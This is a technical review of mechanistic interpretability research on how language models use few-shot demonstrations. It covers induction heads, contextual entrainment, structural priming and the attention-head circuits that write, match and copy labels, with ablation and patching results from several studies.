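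A longer match removes most of this distraction. If the head compares two tokens and each match adds 2 to the score, every label has a weight of e⁴, because both "Sentiment" and the colon match. The first word of each review has a weight of only e², because just the colon matches. Ignoring all other positions, the labels' share of the attention rises from 8/17, or 47%, to 87%. But the labels still all have the same weight, so three quarters of what the head copies from them is "positive" and one quarter is "negative". To distinguish them by literal matching, the head would have to compare words in the reviews, and it might then give more weight to the label of a review that happens to end in the same word as the new one, which has little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film.

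The effect on the margin is simple to calculate if nothing else in the network reacts. Let g be the number of nats by which the head would raise the margin if it copied only "negative", and lower it if it copied only "positive". Then

shift = g · (2/8 − 6/8) = −g/2

In the invented example, a value of 2.77 for g produces the shift of −1.39 nats for both favourable and unfavourable reviews. The shift is zero with four labels of each kind. With eight "positive" labels, it is −2.77 nats, enough to change an unfavourable review's margin from +1.39 to −1.39. A query with a margin above 2.77 with balanced labels would still get the right answer.

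Literal copying could therefore explain why a label influences answers more when it makes up a larger share of the demonstrations, and why the same labels reverse some answers and leave others unchanged. Doubling the prompt to twelve positive and four negative reviews should not change the shift, because attention is an average. Copying would also favour the words shown as labels even if they were meaningless, like Liu's "foo", and with the labels "very positive" and "very negative" it would promote "very" whichever label was more common, because "very" follows every colon. Liu's models did both. A general rise in the probability of words already seen could also explain some of these results, because the labels are repeated words.

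A literal copier can't classify. To assign made-up labels correctly, as Gao and Gao's models did, a model has to connect each label with the kind of text before it. Literal copying also doesn't explain the differences between skin types that Xu and colleagues found. If a model attends equally to all labels, the last one has no advantage.

In Reddy's experiments, a small network learned to limit its answers to the labels in its prompt before it learned to tell which one applied. It saw eight items, each followed directly by one of 32 possible labels, and then had to label a ninth item that belonged to the same class as at least one of the others. The network first learned to choose at random among the labels in the sequence, which raised its chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Later, an induction head formed abruptly and the network began to find the correct label.

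The second step was easier in Reddy's task than it is for film reviews. Each item stood directly before its label, so the previous-token head copied the item itself. In the film-review prompt, the head copies the colon that comes before the label. A later head could select the right label only if the states at the colon or the label contained information about the whole review that it could match by class.

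### Induction scores and what a model relies on

Researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, but a high score on that test doesn't prove that a model relies on the head for anything else. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by training models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights on ordinary text, with or without short snippets in which a random sequence of 20 tokens appears twice. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation. In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers. But the snippets didn't consistently improve few-shot performance. At 1 billion weights, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on a set of simple tasks such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list.

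Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer and, separately, the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in performance on the simple tasks:

| Model size | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | With snippets: induction heads removed | With snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
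| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained with extra copying depended less on their top induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets led several heads to learn the same function, so others could compensate when the top ones were removed. In every case, however, removing induction heads did more harm than removing random ones. That supports Crosbie and Shutova's finding and limits what one can conclude from the scores alone.

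The comparison is weaker for the largest models. At 1 billion weights, the model trained only on ordinary text had higher early peaks in its induction scores and more heads with positive scores (12 versus 6), so the snippets didn't clearly strengthen induction at that size. The 17% improvement after removing random heads from the smallest model also suggests that these measurements are noisy. The snippets also replaced some ordinary text, so the models trained with them had less of it to learn from.

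The number of induction heads is also a poor measure of copying ability. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with an additional component dedicated to copying. Those with 1.7 billion weights were better at repeating a random sequence of 128 tokens than ordinary models, even though they had only 4 induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15. The added component had taken over the copying, so this doesn't show that an ordinary transformer could copy as well with so few induction heads.

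In its simplest form, induction attends to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that these tokens received less than 2% of attention on ordinary prose, and that longer matches attracted more attention. This percentage doesn't measure induction's effect on the answer, since a head can attend weakly to a token and still change its logit. Few-shot prompts also favour induction more than ordinary prose does, because the same words introduce every label.

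## Is it enough for a word to have appeared in the prompt?

A single mention of a word makes a model more likely to use it again, even if the word has nothing to do with the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this effect contextual entrainment. They asked models factual questions with and without a short context in front. For the question of what colour mangoes are on the inside, the four kinds of context look like this:

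- related, a true fact of the same kind: "On the inside, bananas are white."
- irrelevant, a true fact of another kind: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- random, a single arbitrary word: "Promotion"
- counterfactual, a false statement: "On the inside, bananas are green."

Each context contains a wrong answer to the question, such as "white" or "Promotion". These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B over 15 kinds of facts, before and after adding the context:

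| Context | Logit of the wrong answer | Its probability | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.48% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.01% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. In all five, random and irrelevant words became roughly 10 to 100 times more likely. Words from related facts started from a higher probability and became about four to seven times more likely.

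These factors are large, but they multiply small numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer still led by 8.3 nats on average after a random word, down from 13.5.

Related facts also made the correct answer more likely, probably because they clarify the question. Without context, Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russian, its top answers included "Spanish".

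False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. When the question was which continent Greece is on, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia".

### Finding the heads with an on/off mask

To find the attention heads that cause the effect, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B a switch and trained all the switches at once. Testing heads one at a time would have missed those that work together.

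Training needs a slope to follow, and a switch that is either on or off has none. So each head gets a learned number. The method adds random noise to it, squeezes the result between 0 and 1, and rounds it to on or off when running the model. To update the number, it uses the slope of the unrounded value. The model's own weights stay fixed while training minimizes

loss = logit(wrong answer) − logit(correct answer) + λ · (average probability that a head is off)

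The last term keeps the number of disabled heads small, and λ sets how much each one costs.

For questions about capital cities, the search switched off 36 heads, or 3.5%. The table shows the average results on test questions:

| Condition | Logit of the wrong capital | Its rank among all tokens | Lead of the correct capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, no context | 8.75 | 1,757 | 10.76 |
| Intact, with context | 12.99 | 38 | 7.69 |
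| 36 heads off, no context | 7.87 | 1,707 | 11.62 |
| 36 heads off, with context | 8.01 | 1,290 | 13.20 |

With the heads turned off, the context raised the wrong capital's logit by 0.14 instead of 4.24. The model ranked the correct capital first in all four conditions, so the heads changed the size of its lead but not the top answer.

With the heads switched off, the correct capital had a larger lead than it had without any context. This increase was greater for questions about which company made a product, where the correct answer led by about 9 nats without context, 3.6 with it, and 16.5 once the heads were off. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so the search can also pick heads that reduce the correct answer's lead for other reasons.

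The 36 heads are not the only set the search can find. Five further searches on the same relation found between 60 and 96 heads. For any two of these sets, 32% to 55% of the heads that appeared in at least one were in both, compared with 3% to 5% expected by chance. Niu and colleagues suggest that backup heads may be able to take over the same function.

Few-shot performance barely fell without the 36 heads. An answer counted as right if it was among the model's top three. Accuracy on correcting misspelled words fell from 94.6% to 91.6% with two examples and from 99.0% to 98.4% with five. Translation accuracy with five examples fell from 98.6% to 97.2%.

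### One set of heads or many?

The searches found different sets of heads for different kinds of facts, from 30 heads for a country's language to 110 for a product's maker. Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a task. But in their results, switching off the heads for capital cities increased the correct answer's lead for all 14 other kinds of facts. For a country's largest city, it worked almost as well as switching off the heads found for that kind of fact.

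Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this overlap directly. They used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" for 19 kinds of relations in Llama-3.1-8B. For each set of heads, they measured

recovery = (margin with heads off − margin with heads on, both with context) / (margin without context − margin with context)

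where the margin is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. A recovery of 1 means that switching off the heads exactly cancels the effect of the context. Sets of 80 heads found separately for each relation reached 1.40 on average. A single set of 80 found on a mixture of all the relations reached 1.46, while heads that turned up in few of the separate searches reached only 0.08. Most of the effect therefore runs through heads that many relations share. The relation still matters somewhat, since a set found on one relation worked best on that relation and better on similar relations than on dissimilar ones.

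The effect is also spread over many heads. The top 20 heads from the mixed search gave a recovery of only 0.21. As in Niu and colleagues' experiments, the larger sets overshot.

Zheng and Shi counted only questions on which the model preferred the correct answer without context and the context cut that answer's lead by at least 0.5 nats. Of 2,280 test questions, 1,722 met both conditions, but fewer than half did for relations about the attributes of things. So a word's appearance in the prompt doesn't reliably bring it closer to being the model's answer, although the filter doesn't show how many questions failed because the model didn't prefer the correct answer without context. A related fact can also raise the scores of both answers, leaving the gap between them about the same.

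### Is this induction with a loose match?

Niu and colleagues argue that entrainment differs from induction because it needs no repeated cue and because the content of the context affects its strength. The second reason is weak because Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads match by meaning, so their copying could also depend on content.

The first reason holds only for some of the prompts. In the mango example, "are" comes directly before "white" in the related context and again at the end of the question, so an ordinary induction head could copy "white". In the irrelevant context, the match is looser, between "is" and "are". The random word comes first in the prompt, so no earlier word could serve as a cue, but it still became at least ten times more likely in every model.

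Loose matching therefore can't explain all of entrainment, but it could explain much of the entrainment that follows related facts. The head experiments used contexts of this kind, which stated a true or false fact of the same type as the question. Niu and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the answer, not by how well they copy repeated random tokens, so some of them may be induction heads. A better test would search for heads using only random words as context and then measure their induction scores.

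The few-shot results are indirect evidence that the two groups of heads differ. When Crosbie and Shutova removed about ten induction heads from a similar model, the model benefited much less from its demonstrations, whereas removing 36 entrainment heads did little harm. But their tasks required the model to choose between labels shown in the prompt. Spelling correction and translation require a new word each time, so the comparison isn't direct.

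### Whole sentences

In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) extended the measurement to whole sentences in 26 models. They put "Paris is part of France." before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and computed the probability that the model would answer with the sentence about Paris. They measured how much the context changed the sentence's average log-probability per token. In one test, with statements of opinion as context, the change was 3.91 nats for the smallest Qwen3 model and 3.35 for one with 32 billion weights, so the context multiplied the probability of each token by an average of about 50 in the small model and 28 in the large one.

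Ordinary induction probably accounts for much of this rise. In this measure, the model receives the sentence one token at a time. It has no such cue for the first token, but once it has seen "Paris", it can predict "is part of France" by copying the words that followed "Paris" earlier in the prompt.

The context affected freely written answers as well. Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.4% of the factual questions correctly without context, 44.7% after a true statement about something else, and 22.4% after a false statement about the subject of the question. Accuracy fell less for its instruction-tuned version, from 79.2% without context to 73.0% after the true statement and 55.3% after the false one.

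Liu and Chu also found heads that worked across relations. They trained a separate mask for each of 16 relations and selected the heads that at least half of the masks switched off, which came to 2% to 4% of all heads. Disabling them reduced entrainment across six models from an average rise of 2.02 nats per token to 1.11, while disabling random heads left it at 2.01. Accuracy after a true statement rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, which closed less than a quarter of the gap to the 77.5% accuracy without any context.

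### Larger models

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment by single words in seven Cerebras-GPT models. The table compares the smallest, with 111 million weights, and the largest, with 13 billion:

| Context | Rise in the wrong answer's logit, smallest | Largest | Correct answer's lead with context, smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 | 5.54 | 8.24 |
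| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 | 3.33 | 5.96 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 | −4.09 | 4.37 |
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 | −5.53 | 1.03 |

The rise grew with model size for random and irrelevant words and shrank for related and false statements. Six Pythia models showed the same pattern. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at ignoring false claims but worse at ignoring irrelevant words. The conclusion about irrelevant words needs qualifying, because the correct answer's lead after a random word was also larger in the biggest model. The correct answer's logit had grown by more than enough to offset the extra entrainment.

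Among these models, those with 1.3 billion or more weights were less affected by false statements than by related true ones. Niu and colleagues found the opposite, but the two experiments used different kinds of false statements. Before asking about the capital of Germany, Kukreja and colleagues inserted "The capital of Germany is Munich", which contradicts what the model may know about the answer. Niu and colleagues made false claims about a different subject, which don't contradict the correct answer.

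For whole sentences, by contrast, Liu and Chu found that larger models were less entrained by true statements but slightly more entrained by false ones. So model size alone doesn't predict how strongly a model will repeat its context.

### When a phrase keeps recurring

A model that continues its own text can reinforce a repetition. If it writes a word because the prompt already contains it, the prompt for the next step contains that word twice. Edelman and colleagues' formula for the best estimate from counts, (c + 1)/(N + k), shows why more copies should make a good predictor more confident. If a phrase has had the same continuation every time (c = N) and there are ten possible tokens (k = 10), the estimated probability of that continuation is 2/11, or 18%, after one occurrence, 31% after three and 55% after ten. This inference is sensible when someone else wrote the text, but a model continuing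 its own output treats its earlier guesses as new evidence.

One of Liu and Chu's tests resembles a single turn of this loop. They put a model's answer to an opinion question in front of the same question and asked again. Supportive answers stayed supportive in 94% of cases, and opposing ones stayed opposed in 79%. When the prompt instead contained an opinion on a different topic, 73% to 82% of supportive answers and 55% to 64% of opposing ones stayed the same, depending on which side that opinion took. The model kept its original position more often after seeing its own answer than after seeing another opinion, but a single repetition can't show whether the effect keeps growing.

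Whether the effect grows with repetition matters for the film reviews. If a single appearance were all that counted, a prompt with six positive and two negative demonstrations would raise both labels' logits equally and leave the margin between them unchanged. With eight positive demonstrations, only the logit for "positive" would rise. Mere presence could therefore help explain why Qwen3-8B's accuracy collapsed in Liu's experiment when the last "dog" label disappeared from the prompt. It couldn't explain why a larger majority shifts the answer more while both labels are still present. That would require each additional copy to add to the effect, which the main entrainment experiments didn't test because they put only one word or statement before each question.

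### Priming without shared words

Text can also raise the probability of words it doesn't contain. Liu and Chu scored opinion statements that neither appeared in the prompt nor answered the question. An unrelated opinion in the context raised the statements' log-probability by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 nats per token in the smallest models and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu attribute this to similar topic or style. It may be a form of semantic priming, in which a word or statement makes others with a related meaning more likely, but the test doesn't separate the effect of meaning from that of style.

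Structural priming is a cleaner case, because researchers can repeat the form of a sentence while changing all of its words. Jumelet and colleagues compared the forms "gave the boy the ball" and "gave the ball to the boy" in GPT-2 large and several models with seven billion weights. In their strictest test, the first sentence and the target sentence shared no words, not even "the" or "to", and no word in one was closely associated in meaning with a word in the other.

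Depending on the model, only 26% to 38% of the items showed priming for both forms. For the others, a first sentence of the same form made at least one of the two target sentences less likely. In people, priming usually works for both forms, even if it is stronger for one. When Jumelet and colleagues left out the opening words that both target sentences share, the results became more balanced between the two forms.

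Shared words made priming stronger and more balanced, but not always by making the sentence form itself more likely. When the two sentences shared nouns, the gain appeared only at those nouns, which looks like simple word repetition. A shared verb also raised the probability of the nouns that followed it, as if a person had become more likely after "gave" in one form and a thing in the other. Shared prepositions strengthened priming considerably, although structural priming in people doesn't depend on repeating such words.

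Rarer elements in the first sentence led to stronger priming, as they do in people. For example, a verb in a form it rarely takes has more influence than the same verb in its usual form. A head that copied each word in proportion to its frequency would not produce this pattern. The stronger influence of false statements in Niu and colleagues' experiments might have a similar cause, since false statements are also unexpected, but they did not test this.

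Jumelet and colleagues measured output probabilities without ablating or patching any heads, so their results don't show which heads cause structural priming. A head that only copies literally couldn't produce the effect in their strictest test, because there was no shared word to match. A head that matches words by their role in the sentence could in principle produce it, much as one of Olsson and colleagues' heads matched lines by their pattern. Patching activations between runs that begin with the two forms could test this.

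## How does a model find the label that goes with a new example?

To label the ninth film review by copying, a model has to copy the labels of earlier reviews with the same verdict, even if they share no words with the new one. A head that only matches identical words can't do this, so the network has to store whether each earlier review is favourable or unfavourable somewhere a later head can compare it with the new one. Since 2023, several studies have found this information at the label positions, where the demonstrations' labels appear in the prompt.

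### Information gathers at the labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (*Label Words are Anchors*, 2023) traced how information moves through the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT2-XL on four classification tasks. They estimated the importance of each attention connection by multiplying its attention weight by the slope of the model's loss with respect to that weight. Connections from a demonstration's text to its label were important in early layers, while connections from the labels to the last position dominated in later layers.

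They then prevented the labels from attending to any earlier text. This changed many of the model's answers when done in the first five layers, but had almost no effect in the last five. Doing the same to random words instead of labels had little effect in either set of layers. Their evidence for the later layers was a correlation. About 80% of the time, a label that the model chose had received more attention than one it didn't choose.

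Wang and colleagues tested more directly what the label positions contain by replacing the demonstrations with the stored states of only the labels and the formatting words, such as "Sentiment:". GPT-J, which has six billion weights, gave the same answer as with the full demonstrations for 89% of the queries, and its accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%. Agreement was 53% when the model received the same words as plain text, without the reviews, so the stored states contained information about the reviews that the words alone did not. Other positions also held useful information, since the best of 20 random selections of them reached 71% agreement.

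### A circuit with three steps

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, proposed a sequence of steps for Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion weights:

1. The model gathers the content of each text at the token just before its label, here the colon.
2. Attention heads copy this content from the colon to the label, whose state then holds both the content of the text and the identity of the label.
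3. At the end of the prompt, other heads compare the query's colon with the label positions and copy from those that are similar.

The second and third steps correspond to the two heads of an induction circuit, but they operate on a summary of a whole text instead of a single token. Cho and colleagues tested whether such a summary exists by using a simple classifier to read the state at the query's colon after layer 34 of 80 in Llama-3-70B. The classifier got 84% of the texts right, compared with 66% for the model's own answers. The second step also occurred when the researchers attached a wrong label to a text, so the copying does not depend on whether the label is correct.

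They tested the steps by removing attention connections from all layers of Llama-3-8B, which had an accuracy of 68.6% with four demonstrations:

| Connections removed | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| From the demonstrations' texts to the colons after them | −30.6 |
| From the query's text to its colon | −28.4 |
| From the colons to the labels after them | −3.4 |
| From the labels to the query's colon | −10.2 |
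| None, but without any demonstrations | −17.9 |

Removing equal numbers of random connections lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Copying from the labels to the query therefore matters, but blocking it removed only 57% of the accuracy the model gained from its demonstrations. Cho and colleagues describe some other ways the model can find the label. For instance, the query's colon can attend to earlier colons, where the model has already predicted a label for each demonstration from the ones before it. Removing all connections between colons lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The final layer can also decode the query's class directly from the query's colon, without using any demonstration.

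Removing the connections from colons to labels had only a small effect, which doesn't fit well with the claim that this circuit dominates. One possible reason is that the labels also receive the class of a text directly from its words. More than half of the heads that attended strongly to the labels did not favour the labels that matched the query, so much of the copying in the third step was not selective.

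*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) examined a related mechanism in Gemma-2 2B, in which the model first processes each example in its context and then combines the results. It reports that the first stage's importance differed between tasks and may be greater when the examples are ambiguous.

### Pairs of prompts that differ in one place

The most detailed account so far is by Gao and Gao, who studied the base models Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each line of their prompts held a short text, an arrow and a made-up label, except the last, which ended at the arrow. In one prompt, "The omelet was folded over melted cheese" had the label "foo" and "a wonderful, heartfelt film" had the label "bar". Other prompts contrasted animals with food, English with Spanish, or questions with statements. Some used invented words that ended in "-om" in one class and "-ak" in the other. Most tests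 used three or six labeled examples of each class.

The researchers mainly used activation patching between two prompts that matched token for token except for a single sentence, the labels or the query. They copied each internal state from one prompt's run into the other's and measured how much this changed the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. They confirmed each group of attention heads on prompts they had not used to select it.

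### Separating the key from the value

If the model looks up labels by class, the class of a demonstration's sentence should affect the key at its label position, and therefore how much attention that position receives. The label itself should affect the value, which the head copies.

In the first experiment, Gao and Gao exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which made the other label correct. In the second, they left the labels alone and replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class. The table shows the effect on the margin in Qwen3-4B, followed by the part that they could reproduce by patching only the keys or only the values of the eight most selective reader heads:

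| Change to the prompt | Total effect (nats) | Keys only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced by one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The values accounted for the effect of exchanging the labels, and the keys for the effect of changing the class. Patching the values at the labels in all heads of layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect of exchanging the labels. Groups of four heads share their keys and values in this model, and three of the 72 groups in those layers accounted for about half of the effect.

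These tests are informative because they patch only part of the network. Patching the keys and values at the labels in every layer reproduces the whole effect of exchanging the labels in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the labels are the only tokens that differ between the two prompts.

The evidence about the key is less consistent. For all heads in layers 21 to 29, the paper's text attributes 2.35 of the 2.87 nats to the keys alone, but its results table lists the same figure for keys and values together. Replacing a sentence also had much smaller effects in the other two models, 0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.23 in Llama. In Llama, most of the effect passed through the label positions in the middle layers, as one would expect if the model writes the class there after the early layers and uses it before the late ones.

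As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with a different one of the same class and length, which changed Qwen's margin by only 0.08 nats on average. They conclude that only the class of a demonstration affects the answer, whatever else the label position stores. But an average can be near zero because opposite effects on individual prompts cancel out. Lookup can explain the differences between skin types that Xu and colleagues found only if the label positions record skin type as well as the diagnosis.

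### How the class reaches the label

In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 write the class into the label positions. Each of these writer heads attends from a label back to the words of the sentence before it and adds a vector for the sentence's class to the label's state. The vector points in opposite directions for the two classes, along a line that stays the same whichever label the sentence has. This direct route from sentence to label may explain why removing the connections from colons to labels had so little effect in Llama-3-8B.

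The effect is spread across many writer heads. No single one accounted for more than 5% of it, while the top twenty together accounted for 64% to 92%. Ablating six writer heads did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers.

Gao and Gao also added the class vector by hand. In SmolLM3, on tasks the model had failed on its own, adding it to the labels in one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, and splitting the same amount across four layers raised it by 0.56. Doubling the amount reduced the single-layer gain to 0.20 but increased the four-layer gain to 0.69. They take this as a sign that each layer transforms the previous layer's output, so a single large addition can't replace the gradual process.

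The models never learned to sort words by some rules, such as their third letter or whether they had an even number of letters, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. For these rules, a linear classifier could not find the class at the arrow in any layer. When Gao and Gao wrote a class vector into both the labels of the matching demonstrations and the query, accuracy on the even-or-odd task rose from 50% to 71%. Writing it into only the labels or only the query didn't help. The researchers supplied the classification themselves, so this shows only that the later steps can use a class once the model represents it.

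### Matching the query

The model also needs a representation of the query's class at the final arrow. In Qwen3-4B, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write much of it. Replacing the query with a sentence of the other class changed the margin by 1.33 nats, and patching the outputs of these two heads reproduced 0.53 nats (40%) of that change. Random pairs of heads from the same layers reproduced less than 0.05 nats.

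The vector that these heads write for the query is almost unrelated to the one that the writer heads put into the labels (their cosine is 0.07). A head can still match them, because it multiplies the state at the arrow by its query matrix and the state at the label by its key matrix before comparing the results. About 64% of the squared length of the query's vector lay in directions that the readers' query matrices use for this comparison, while a random set of directions of the same size would contain 4%. When Gao and Gao held the attention queries in layers 24 to 35 at their original values, the effect of patching the two heads fell from 0.53 to 0.04 nats.

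About ninety reader heads then compare the query's class with the keys at the label positions and copy the labels that match. In the film-review prompt, they would attend more to each of the two "negative" labels than to each of the six "positive" ones, because the ninth review is unfavourable. Ablating twenty reader heads together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads had almost no effect (+0.02).

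The readers collect the labels at the last position, but they directly contribute only a small part of the answer's score. Gao and Gao split the 0.68-nat difference between the two labels' logits into one contribution per component. Attention in the last six layers added 0.66 nats, attention in layers 21 to 29 added 0.14, and late feed-forward layers subtracted 0.11.

To check whether the last layers depend on the readers, the researchers replaced the readers' outputs with those from a prompt that called for the other label. With the labels "quil" and "zorp", patching twenty readers reproduced 1.08 nats of the 1.80-nat difference between the two prompts. This fell to 0.81 when the researchers also held the inputs to the later attention heads at their original values, and to 0.39 when they held the inputs to the later feed-forward layers as well. About a third of the readers' effect therefore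 reaches the logits directly, and the rest goes through later layers.

### The repeat signal and the attention sink

Looking up a label is useful only if the prompt contains example pairs that the model should follow. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% of the time with two, and 96% of the time with six. Accuracy can fall below 50% because the model may continue with a word that isn't a label.

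More demonstrations also provide more information about the classes, so the rise alone doesn't show that repetition matters. Gao and Gao compared two versions of each four-demonstration prompt, with the same sentences but different labels. In one version, "foo" and "bar" each appeared twice. In the other, the last two labels were new words, so every label appeared once. Qwen3-4B answered with a label for only 10% of the prompts without a repeated label.

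The model starts to distinguish these prompts in layers 1 to 9, where sixteen heads attend from each label to earlier copies of the same token. In layers 20 to 23, other heads attend about equally to all the label positions and collect the result at the arrow. There, a single direction in the residual stream separates the two kinds of prompt, with the state's position along it at about +18 when labels repeated and about −21 when they didn't. Ablating the sixteen early heads moved the position from +18.3 to −0.3, about halfway to the value for prompts without repetition. Gao and Gao don't know where the other half of the difference comes from.

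The signal changes what the readers attend to. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head that has nothing to copy still has to attend to something. In these models, it attends mostly to the first position, which acts as an attention sink by receiving the attention that doesn't go elsewhere. On prompts with four different labels, one strong reader gave the sink 91% of its attention and so copied almost nothing from the labels.

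Adding the repeat signal to such a prompt lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats in three readers. A drop of 3.65 nats divides the ratio of the sink's attention to that of a matching label by e^3.65, or about 38. The signal also increased the readers' preference for matching labels over other labels, but only by 0.34 to 0.48 nats. It therefore mainly shifts the readers' attention from the sink to the labels, and has little effect on which labels they attend to.

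This route through the readers explains only part of the signal's effect on the answer. When Gao and Gao ablated the early heads and added the signal by hand, the margin on prompts without repeated labels rose 0.58 nats above its original value. When they removed the signal from just the queries of twenty readers, the margin still rose 0.43 nats. With twice as much signal added, the rises were 0.90 and 0.61 nats. A quarter to a third of the effect therefore passed through those queries, and the experiments did not show how the rest reached the answer.

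The signal depends on the whole prompt, so a label that appears once can still be retrieved if other labels repeat. This fits Liu's finding that one "dog" label after seven "cat" labels was enough to restore the right answer. With eight "cat" labels, the repetition would also direct the attention heads that read labels to the right positions, but "cat" would be the only label to copy. Liu didn't examine the attention heads, so this explanation remains untested.

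To investigate why such a signal might develop, Gao and Gao also trained small transformers with 3.4 million weights from scratch. No signal formed when the demonstrations always predicted the answer, even if some prompts had no repeated label. In another version of the training data, the answer was unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five networks learned this version, and all four developed the signal. Their margins were about 9 nats when labels repeated and about 2 when they didn't. Gao and Gao suggest that ordinary text has a similar effect in training, because a pairing that occurs only once is weak evidence that it will hold again.

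### Why no single head is necessary

Ablating any one reader head in Qwen3-4B reduced the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao explain this by the limited size of each head's output. No head directly added more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. Changing the margin by 1.3 nats requires at least four, because a single head's contribution can change from +0.2 to −0.2 nats.

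This argument gives a minimum number of heads, but it doesn't explain why the model uses so many more. By the same arithmetic, four heads would be enough for the 0.68-nat margin that the researchers split into contributions. But it took 14 heads to produce half of the direct change between the two classes, and 46 to produce 80%.

Another test suggests that the heads also carry different information. Doubling the output of three strong readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats with "quil" and "zorp", compared with 0.04 for three random heads. But when Gao and Gao ablated the other seventeen of the top twenty readers, the margin fell by 0.89 nats, and multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of the loss. Multiplying by eight made things worse. If small outputs were the only reason for using many heads, amplifying a few should have recovered more. The paper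 does not explain why training spreads the task across heads this way.

### How much of the answer the identified heads produce

The most demanding test is to keep only the identified heads and see whether the model still answers correctly. Gao and Gao did this at the last position of the prompt in Qwen3-4B. Their first list had 67 heads, and a search for omissions added another twelve. They replaced the outputs of all other heads there with outputs from another prompt that used the same pair of labels, and left the late feed-forward layers in place. These are the resulting margins in nats:

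| Heads left in place at the last position | "quil" and "zorp" | "foo" and "bar" |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| The 79 identified heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| A similar number of random heads | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |

The paper summarizes this as keeping about 60% of the margin with both pairs of labels. That is right for "quil" and "zorp", but the table gives 49% for "foo" and "bar". The figure for that pair reaches 60% when average outputs replace those of the removed heads. The choice of replacement mattered even more in an earlier test of the first 67 heads, where the identified heads did no better than random ones when the researchers used averages from ordinary text.

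They later added 110 heads found using meaningful words as labels, for a total of 189 of the model's 1,152 heads. This set produced margins 1.26 and 0.89 nats larger than those of the intact model. It is therefore enough to choose the right label, but it does not reproduce the model's confidence, because many of the omitted heads normally lower the margin. Some of these are brake heads, which act against labels that other heads are copying.

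All of these tests leave the network intact at every earlier position, including the labels. They show that the identified heads can read the stored information, but they don't test whether the twenty writer heads are enough to store it.

### Other models and other sizes

The readers carried information about the right label in all three models. This table gives the results with "quil" and "zorp" for a pair of prompts that called for different labels:

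| Model | Total difference (nats) | Reproduced by twenty readers | With the inputs to later layers held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −1.80 | −1.08 | −0.39 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −2.05 | −2.16 | −0.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.92 | −0.86 | −1.09 |

In Qwen and SmolLM3, later layers pass on much of what the readers collect. In Llama, holding those layers fixed did not reduce the effect, so its readers appear to influence the logits directly. Two heads write much of the query's class in Qwen, while many heads share this function in the other models.

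The repeat signal also varied across the three models. When no label repeated in the prompt, Llama still answered with a label 67% of the time, and Qwen did so 10% of the time. Adding the signal raised the margin in all three models, and ablating the early heads that detect repetition weakened the signal on prompts with repeated labels. But this ablation raised the margin by 0.90 nats in SmolLM3 and lowered it by 0.39 nats in Llama. Gao and Gao consider the link between those heads and the model's answers established only in Qwen, because the same heads carry other information in the other two models.

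In Llama-3.2-3B, the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores kept some readers' attention on the sink, and ablating them raised the margin by about one nat. Crosbie and Shutova, however, found that induction heads helped the larger Llama-3-8B use its demonstrations. The models and prompts differ, but the two results are another reason not to infer a head's effect on the answer from its induction score.

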